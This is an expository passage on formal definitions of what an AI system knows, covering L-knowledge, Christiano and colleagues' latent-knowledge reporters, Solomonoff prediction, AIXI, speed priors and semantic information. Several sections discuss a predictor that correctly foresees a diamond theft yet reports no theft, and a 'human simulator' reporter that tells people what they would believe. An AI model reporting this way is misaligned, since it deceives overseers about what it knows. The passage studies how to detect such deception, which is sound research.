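*Knowledge of knowledge* also requires the system to know what it knows. A person might sincerely believe that water consists of tiny demons, yet make all the predictions a chemist would. A slightly different version of that person could report the chemistry, but the actual person doesn't know that they know it. Demski had no formal definition of this kind of knowledge, but he suggested that deceiving people requires it. If so, a reporter that revealed only what the system knows it knows might still prevent deception.

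### The definition of L-knowledge

L-knowledge is Demski's provisional definition of computationally accessible knowledge. Let X be a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. A program p receives a complete record of the predictor's computation in some situation and outputs two bits. The first bit states whether p can determine X in this situation. If it is 1, the second bit gives the value of X, which must be correct. The predictor has L-knowledge of X in that situation if the first bit is 1 and

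|p| + log T < L,

where |p| is the length of p in bits and T is its running time. The sum is the same one that Levin complexity minimises. A program of 2,000 bits that runs for 2^30 steps, for example, shows that the predictor has L-knowledge for every L above 2,030.

The first bit lets the program decline to answer. Without it, the program would have to answer correctly in every situation, including those where the predictor has no knowledge of the answer. Judging the program on a single situation wouldn't work either, because in any one situation either "print 0" or "print 1" gives the right answer.

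Demski noticed that the opt-out bit leaves a loophole. A program can recognise one situation, give a built-in answer there, and opt out of all the others. Suppose there are 2^1,000 possible situations, each with a different record. A fingerprint of 1,010 bits will almost always pick out one of them, because the chance that any other record has the same fingerprint is less than one in a thousand. The routine that computes the fingerprint adds a few thousand bits, but the whole program is still short. For any L above the program's total, the predictor has L-knowledge of every yes-or-no fact in that situation.

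Demski didn't consider this a serious problem for safety. If the definition includes too much, a reporter that reveals all L-knowledge will sometimes tell people things the predictor didn't really know, which does no harm. Demski worried more that it might include too little. For instance, it excludes a program that is right 95% of the time, so he suggested allowing a certain error rate.

Demski also considered knowledge that a system uses in its plans. He contrasted a system that secretly takes the diamond with one that notices a thief but does nothing, because its reward doesn't depend on the diamond. L-knowledge gives a meaning to the complaint that the second system could have taken the theft into account. For the first, Demski conjectured that a system whose plans depend on X has L-knowledge of X for some fairly low L.

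### The encrypted book and the 128-bit key

As a measure of how usable a store is, L-knowledge should distinguish the plain SuperSort book from the encrypted one. Suppose the cipher uses a 128-bit key and a program d can answer a question from the plain book. To use the encrypted copy, d would need a decryption routine and either the key or a way to search for it. Including the key increases the length of d by the routine plus 128 bits and hardly affects the running time. Searching the 2^128 possible keys until the decrypted text is readable adds little more than the routine to the length, but adds about 128 to the logarithm of the running time.

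The two changes are about equal at Levin's exchange rate, but they differ greatly in practice. A reader who has the key can use the book at once, whereas searching for the key at 10^18 keys a second would take about 10 trillion years.

The length limit L can exclude the encrypted book and include the plain one only if it falls between the lengths of the programs needed to read them. Those lengths are nearly equal, because both programs must be able to read English and answer questions about it. A small language model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits. Decryption adds a 128-bit key, less than a hundred-millionth of that, and a routine of perhaps several thousand bits, both negligible by comparison. The encrypted book therefore counts as known under any L that leaves a reasonable margin for such a program.

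The gap also varies from book to book. A decoder for English would need at least a dictionary to use an unencrypted French copy. Matching 10,000 French words to 10,000 English ones takes more than 100,000 bits, far more than the key and the decryption routine take. The French book would therefore rank as harder to use than the encrypted English one under L-knowledge.

Separate limits on a program's length and running time would solve half of the problem. A limit of 2^60 steps excludes a program that searches through every key, but it still allows a decoder that contains the right key.

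### Fixing the decoder before the key

In the definition of a one-way function, cryptographers avoid this problem by fixing the program before drawing the random input it has to recover. The same test for the book would fix the decoder, draw a random key, encrypt the book with it, and measure how often the decoder can answer within the time limit. The table assumes that the cipher has no weakness.

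| Decoder | Added to length, apart from the routines | Added to log time | Share of keys for which it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains one key | 128 bits | Almost nothing | 1 in 2^128 |
| Contains a million keys | 128 million bits | About 20 | About 1 in 2^108 |
| Tries 2^60 keys | Almost nothing | 60 | 1 in 2^68 |
| Tries every key | Almost nothing | 128 | All |

With a limit of 2^60 trials, the last decoder fails and the others almost never succeed, while a decoder for the plain book succeeds every time. The limit on length can now be generous, because even 16 billion bits would hold only 125 million keys, a negligible share of the total. Fixing the program before the situation is drawn also closes Demski's loophole, because a program that recognises one situation in 2^1,000 will opt out of almost every situation drawn at random.

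The test also gives the right result for a machine that stores both an encrypted file and its key. The decoder doesn't need to contain the key, because it can read whichever key is in the store.

The drawback is that the result no longer describes a single store. It is an average over all the stores the random draw could have produced, so someone has to decide what was left to chance. Suppose a publisher encrypts all its books with the same key. A decoder with that key built in always works over the family of that publisher's books, but almost never works over the family of books encrypted with all possible keys. Each of the publisher's encrypted books belongs to both families, so the book alone doesn't determine which family to average over.

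It is also possible to randomize too much. If the language of the book were drawn at random after the decoder was fixed, no decoder of reasonable length could read even a plain copy. Trained neural networks present this problem because two networks that make the same predictions may represent the facts differently. A decoder fixed before training would probably fail on most of them unless it included a procedure for learning each network's representation, and the time limit would then have to cover that learning as well.

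### Knowledge that changes what a model does

Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, and they expect to rely on human judgement until someone solves the problem. But they list signs that a model knows a fact. Some feature of its computation should reliably track the fact, and the model should achieve a lower *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, because of this tracking. In a discussion with Demski, Christiano summarised the idea as the model behaving differently depending on the fact in order to lower its loss.

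This definition separates the two SuperSort books without needing a limit L. A model that copies an encrypted book into its memory and never decrypts it will behave the same way whatever the book contains, so it doesn't know the contents, even if someone else could write a program to decrypt them. A model that finds the key and uses the algorithm does know them.

The definition depends on what the model does with the fact, so it excludes stored information that the model could use but doesn't. It excludes the unused map on the sinking ship for the same reason. A predictor might represent the diamond's position behind a screen even if that position never affects what the camera shows. That wouldn't lower the loss, so by this definition the predictor wouldn't know where the diamond was, although a short program might be able to read the position from its state.

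Christiano and colleagues can set aside, for now, cases where it is unclear whether the model knows something, because each method they examine has a counterexample in which the model clearly knows that its answer is wrong. In one such case, the model correctly predicts the effects of a theft but answers that no theft occurred. Christiano noted that unclear cases matter more to someone trying to prove the problem unsolvable, because the proof may depend on whether the model really knows.

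### How complex a translator can be

To train a reporter, people could watch videos and label whether the diamond is safe in cases simple enough for them to judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would give the same answers in all these cases. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. Only the direct translator would report a theft that no person could detect.

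A penalty on long programs favours the direct translator only while it is shorter than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, while the translator needs only to locate a few human concepts in the predictor's state. But the human model has a fixed size, and the translator may have to get longer as the predictor grows. To count the people in a room, for example, it might have to connect human concepts to solid objects, then molecules, then atoms, then quantum fields. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit to the translator's length, so it could eventually become longer than the human simulator.

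A penalty on running time has a similar weakness. The translator should be fast because it can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, answering a question may require reading a great many of them. The human simulator may be faster if it can draw conclusions from the video easily enough. Including very hard problems in the training data, such as decrypting a message in the video, might not help, because both reporters might fail on them.

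Demski argued that if the translator can be arbitrarily complex, no feasible method can find it. A search usually has to run its candidates, so it can't succeed quickly if the right one runs slowly. Anyone who hopes for a solution therefore needs to argue that the translator's complexity is limited.

Christiano replied that the translator may be arbitrarily complex in absolute terms, but probably not relative to the predictor. If the predictor's knowledge consists only of facts it uses to lower its loss, reading them should take no more computation than the relevant part of the predictor does, plus an amount that depends on how the human understands the world. A larger predictor may need a larger translator, but the predictor also took more compute to train, so training the two together might not be much harder than training the predictor alone.

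This argument depends on defining knowledge by use. Suppose the predictor represents a sheet of paper with a 2,048-bit RSA number on it. A person can ask for the number or for its prime factors, but the predictor needs only the number to predict the video. Christiano's limit covers only the question about the number itself. If the reporter has to answer every question that the predictor's state determines, it has to factor the number, and other questions could be harder still.

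Answering even a simple question may take computation that the predictor never did. The predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without working out whether the diamond is inside. One can estimate the extra work by breaking the question into smaller ones whose answers can each be read directly from the predictor's state. If finding each position takes a 100-bit program and 1,000 steps, and comparing them takes 200 bits and 500 steps, the total is 400 bits and 2,500 steps. The log of 2,500 is about 11, so the predictor has L-knowledge of the answer for any L above about 411. This method gives an upper limit for one question at a time, and the number of possible questions is unlimited.

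### Running a translator and finding one

A low L guarantees that a suitable program exists and runs fast, but not that anyone can find it. For example, the program with the 128-bit key built in takes almost no time to run, but someone without the key would need trillions of years to find it.

More data doesn't necessarily help. Aaronson discusses a theorem by Leslie Valiant about learning from examples. If a learner chooses from a set of H possible rules, it needs about

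m = (1/ε) ln(H/δ)

random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all m examples will then be right on at least a share 1 − ε of new cases. There are about 2^1,001 programs of up to 1,000 bits. With ε and δ both at 1%, about 70,000 examples are enough to choose among them. But trying all the programs would take far too long, and for some natural kinds of rules, Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that any fast method of finding one that fits would also break RSA.

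The theorem also assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the examples, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback. This assumption fails for the reporter, because people can label only the cases they understand but need the reporter for the others. The human simulator fits every labelled example, so even a search with unlimited time could return it instead of the direct translator.

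Demski hoped that a system's knowledge of what it knows would make the translator easier to find. If a system has to know what it knows before it can deceive anyone, its state might already contain much of what a translator needs. That could limit the work of both finding and running the translator, although the reporter would then not reveal everything the system could have worked out.

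## Agents and environments defined by what can be known

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no decoder for it and has to find one from its observations. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to do this, treating an environment as a program that produces the agent's observations. Before any observations arrive, *Solomonoff's prior* gives each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of its shortest program. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program is 20 bits long. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights of all environments add up to at most 1.

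### How many errors an ideal predictor makes

Suppose the environment emits a fixed sequence of bits. At each step, the predictor compares the total weight of the candidate environments that would emit a 0 next with the total weight of those that would emit a 1. It predicts the bit with more weight. After seeing the actual bit, it discards every candidate that would have emitted the other one.

When the predictor makes an error, the environments it discards hold at least half of the remaining weight, because it follows the weighted majority. The total weight starts at 1 or less, so after m errors it is at most 2^(−m). The true environment is never discarded, and its weight is 2^(−K(μ)). Therefore 2^(−K(μ)) ≤ 2^(−m), so the predictor makes at most K(μ) errors, however long the sequence is.

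For example, suppose there are only four possible environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which begin 0000, 0100, 0110 and 0111. The last is the true one, and the predictor chooses 0 when the weights are equal. It gets the first bit right and the next three wrong. The three errors eliminate the environments with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn, leaving only the true one.

No predictor can do much better in every environment. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* points out that for any deterministic predictor, there is a sequence that contradicts every prediction. A sequence that contradicts the first k predictions and then continues with 0s has complexity at most about k + 2 log k, and the predictor makes at least k errors on it.

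The ideal predictor is not computable, because excluding programs that never output another bit would require solving the halting problem.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives a bound of about K(μ|x) + K(ℓ) on the errors still to come after the agent has seen data x of length ℓ. In one of the paper's examples, the environment repeatedly shows the same picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel. If the picture is incompressible, K(μ) is about 6.3 million bits. But once the agent has seen the picture, K(μ|x) is close to zero, so it should make very few further errors.

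### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

If the environment is a pseudorandom generator that emits a million bits from a random 128-bit seed, its description consists of the seed and the generator's c-bit program, so the ideal predictor makes at most about 128 + c errors. If the predictor knows the generator in advance, it makes at most 128 errors, and typically about 64, because each new bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds and about half of its guesses are wrong until only one seed is left.

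A fast predictor without the seed makes about 500,000 errors. If it did noticeably better, a fast test could tell the generator's output from coin tosses by running the predictor and counting its errors. On a million real coin tosses, any predictor makes between 499,000 and 501,000 errors about 95% of the time. (This assumes that the generator is secure.)

Given the first 1,000 bits, a program that contains the generator can try every seed and find the only one that fits. K(μ|x) therefore no longer includes the 128 bits of the seed, and the agent's record already determines the other 999,000 bits. But that search is as infeasible as trying every 128-bit key on the encrypted book, so in practice nobody without the seed can know what comes next, even though the environment has a short description.

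### AIXI and universal intelligence

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's prior with planning. His ideal agent, *AIXI*, takes actions in an unknown environment and receives observations and rewards. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that fits its history, weighted by 2^(−K). It chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, assuming it will also choose its later actions optimally. Hutter notes that an agent maximising only the next reward would play chess very badly.

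Acting can require far more trial and error than predicting. Suppose an environment gives a reward only for entering the right 20-bit code. The code adds only 20 bits to the environment's description, but each failure rules out just one code, so even an ideal agent may need about a million attempts. The halving argument doesn't apply, because the environments the agent discards after a failure may hold very little of the weight.

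In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define the intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum covers all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. AIXI has the highest possible score. The chess computer Deep Blue does well in only one environment, so it scores lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards.

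The formula doesn't limit the agent's time or memory. Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are unavoidable, they apply to every real agent anyway. If they can be avoided, it would be odd to deny that a vastly more powerful machine was intelligent for exceeding them.

The pseudorandom environments partly support this argument. Suppose each correct prediction earns a millionth of a point, so that AIXI gets nearly 1 point and a fast agent gets about 0.5. Each environment has a weight of about 2^(−128−c), and there is one for each of the 2^128 seeds, so together they weigh about 2^(−c), as much as a single environment with a c-bit description. They add nearly the same amount to the score of every fast agent that makes a guess each time, so they hardly affect the ranking of real agents. But they widen the gap between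 real agents and AIXI, which makes that gap a poor guide to how much a real agent could improve.

For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with Levin complexity or with a *speed prior*, which gives less weight to slow programs. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) also suggests the speed prior. The C-Test already uses Levin complexity to grade its questions. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j, whose next letter is m, has a complexity of 9.

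### Priors that count running time

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002, based on the phases of universal search. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, it equals

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x),

summed over the programs p that print x, where t(p, x) is the running time. They also propose a variant:

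S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

The variant trades program length against running time at the same rate as Levin complexity.

The halving argument still applies. Each error removes at least half of the total weight, and the true program p still contributes 2^(−|p|)/t, so a predictor based on S_Kt makes at most |p| + log t errors. If the sequence takes polynomial time to compute, this bound grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. Filan and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for both priors. For S_Kt, they also prove a bound for random sequences from sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. After n bits, the predictor's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities by at most order √(n log n). They leave open whether S_Fast does as well on random sequences.

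No program can compute the priors S_Fast or S_Kt in polynomial time, even approximately. If one could, another fast program could use it to output the less probable bit at every step. A predictor using the prior would then get every bit of this sequence wrong, which contradicts the result that it should make only logarithmically many errors on any sequence that is fast to compute. Filan and colleagues give methods that take exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt.

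The table compares predictors on the pseudorandom environment, assuming that the generator takes 2^30 steps to emit a million bits. It ignores small constants.

| Predictor | Errors in a million bits | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Has the seed and the generator | 0 | 2^30 steps |
| Solomonoff's prior | At most 128 + c | Not computable |
| S_Kt | At most 158 + c | Proved upper limit above 2^(2^128) steps |
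| S_Fast | At most 286 + 2c | Proved upper limit above 2^256 steps |
| Any fast program without the seed | About 500,000 | Feasible |

The speed priors predict this environment almost as well as Solomonoff's prior does, because the environment runs fast. Finding the seed is slow, but the formulas for the priors don't include that time. Filan and colleagues prove that computing S_Fast takes only polynomial time along a sequence that is itself fast to compute, but their bound on that time includes a factor of 2^(2|p|), where |p| is the length in bits of the program that generates the sequence. This factor doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, but it exceeds 2^256, or about 10^77, for a program that contains a 128-bit seed.

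Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called *AIXItl*, has a similar problem. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the idea as running every program of up to l bits for up to t steps in each cycle and choosing the best output. AIXItl considers only programs that it can prove, in a proof of length at most l_P, don't overestimate the reward they will get. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, finding the proofs takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, and each cycle then takes on the order of 2^l × t. AIXItl is therefore about 2^l times slower than the programs whose performance it has to match. If those programs are long enough to contain a 128-bit seed, this factor is more than 2^128.

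A separate objection to speed priors is that the laws of nature need not be fast to compute. Suppose one theory is 1,000 bits long and takes 2^400 steps to run, while a rival that fits the data equally well is 1,300 bits long and takes 2^50. Solomonoff's prior favours the first theory by a factor of 2^300, and S_Kt favours the second by a factor of 2^50. But if there is no limit on how much computation the laws of nature can require, the first theory's slowness is no evidence against it.

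One reply is that the prior can describe the agent's limits instead of the world. No agent could run a theory for 2^400 steps, so an agent loses no usable predictions by preferring the rival. But a speed prior overstates what the agent can do, because it implies that the agent can find the seed of a pseudorandom generator.

A 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk comes closer to describing a bounded agent. As Filan and colleagues explain, it sets two limits on models in advance: they must run within a certain polynomial time, and the number of program bits they use may grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. A polynomial-time predictor can then do well in every environment within these limits. If the limit on program bits is log n, a model of a million observations can use about 20 bits. That allows only about a million candidates, far too few to cover the possible values of a 128-bit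 seed. However, someone has to choose the limits, and the predictor may fail in environments just outside them.

### Information that helps a system persist

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines *semantic information* as the part of the mutual information between a system and its environment that the system needs to maintain its own existence.

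To find this part, they imagine scrambling the information. Birds that remember where they hid food would be more likely to die within a year if someone moved the birds to random places. Swapping rocks between fields would not make the rocks crumble any sooner. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would be in much the same state an hour later as if it had stayed where it was.

The analyst first chooses a system, an environment, a probability distribution over their starting states, and a length of time τ. The *viability* of the system is the negative entropy of its state at time τ. It is high if the system is likely to be in one of a small number of states, as an organism must be to stay alive. The analyst can scramble some of the system's information about the environment by grouping the environment's states, so that the system still has information about which group the environment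 is in but not about which state within the group. The amount of stored semantic information is the least mutual information that such a scrambling can leave without changing the viability.

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's main example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent has exact information about the food's location, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits. At each step, the agent moves towards its target and eats if the food is at most one place away. Without food, it starves after five steps. Death adds 100 bits of entropy, because there are many more states in which the agent is dead than alive.

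If the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it only needs to distinguish place 1, place 5 and the middle group. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the semantic information is their entropy, 1.37 bits, which is about 60% of the total.

Scrambling all the information lowers the viability after five steps by 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits for each bit of mutual information. Most of this drop comes from starvation, whose contribution can be roughly estimated. The agent starves if the food is in place 1 and its target is 3, 4 or 5, or if the food is in place 5 and its target is 1, 2 or 3. These are 6 of the 25 equally likely combinations, and 24% of 100 bits is 24 bits. The full model also includes the entropy of the other states and some random changes.

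In a second version, the agent moves away from its target. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the information is harmful, with a value of −13.7 bits.

### Unread records and slow decoders

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also describe a system with one bit about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits about its environment that don't affect its viability, so only one of the 1,001 bits is semantic. By the same reasoning, the map on the sinking ship contains no semantic information if every ship in the starting distribution sinks before using its map. But if most of the ships use their maps to avoid rocks, scrambling the maps lowers the average viability, so the maps do contain semantic information. The amount also depends on the length of time considered, since a bird's memory of where it hid food may not affect its viability over one autumn afternoon but may matter a great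 deal over a winter.

Viability is defined by entropy, however, so even a record that nobody reads can have value. Suppose half of all ships are about to meet a storm and sink, and a sealed barometer on each ship has already recorded whether a storm is coming. There are two equally likely outcomes, a sunken ship with a record of "storm" and a floating ship with a record of "calm", so the entropy is 1 bit. Scrambling the records makes all four combinations equally likely and raises the entropy to 2 bits. The sealed record therefore has a value of 1 bit, although it never helped keep a ship afloat. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the probability of survival as another possible measure of viability. Under that measure, the record would have no value, since half of the ships sink either way, but someone would have to specify which states count as survival.

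This definition has no separate term for the work of extracting information. That work matters only if it changes what the system can do in the time available. Suppose the food-seeking agent stores its target in code and stands still while decoding it, and let viability be the probability of survival. If decoding takes two steps, the agent can still reach food at either end of the row, and the semantic information is 1.37 bits as before. If decoding takes ten steps, the agent starves before reaching food at either end. Scrambling then makes no difference, so the semantic information is 0, although the mutual information is 2.32 bits in both cases.

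The definition therefore excludes information that takes too long to use, but it applies a single cutoff. Information that takes two steps to decode counts as much as information that takes none, and information that takes ten steps is excluded just like information that takes 2^128. For example, suppose a pseudorandom generator determines where food appears, and an agent has recorded 1,000 bits of its output. The record determines all the later locations, but a fast agent would do about as well with a scrambled copy.

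Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. An investigator could then look for agents by finding the systems and lengths of time with the most semantic information. This comes close to what Flint wanted, because it doesn't take "agent" as a basic term. But the search could be infeasible, since there are about 10^30 ways to divide a grid of just 100 cells into a system and an environment. The definition also leaves out information that serves purposes other than survival. A robot vacuum cleaner's model of its owners' psychology would count only if it affected how long the vacuum cleaner lasted.

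### Agents defined by compression

*From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) describes an agent as a system with limited computing resources that must compress its observations into simple models to persist. The preprint examines whether an agent that knows a system's small-scale rules could work out a concise large-scale model from them, such as one of a tornado. But the analysis gives this agent unlimited computing power and treats simulations that are possible in principle but infeasible as only a "trivial resource barrier". The main obstacle is that no algorithm can find the most concise model in every case, because K is uncomputable. Limiting the models' running time would remove that obstacle, just as it makes K^t computable. An agent with limited resources would then face the difficulty of trying an enormous number of programs, which is the kind of barrier the preprint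 calls trivial.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proposes a measure of what agents learn and another of how much control they have per joule of energy, but it doesn't define agents. The control measure uses *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could convey to its own later sensor readings. Because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the agent could act, an agent that moved at random and used nothing it had learned could still have high empowerment.
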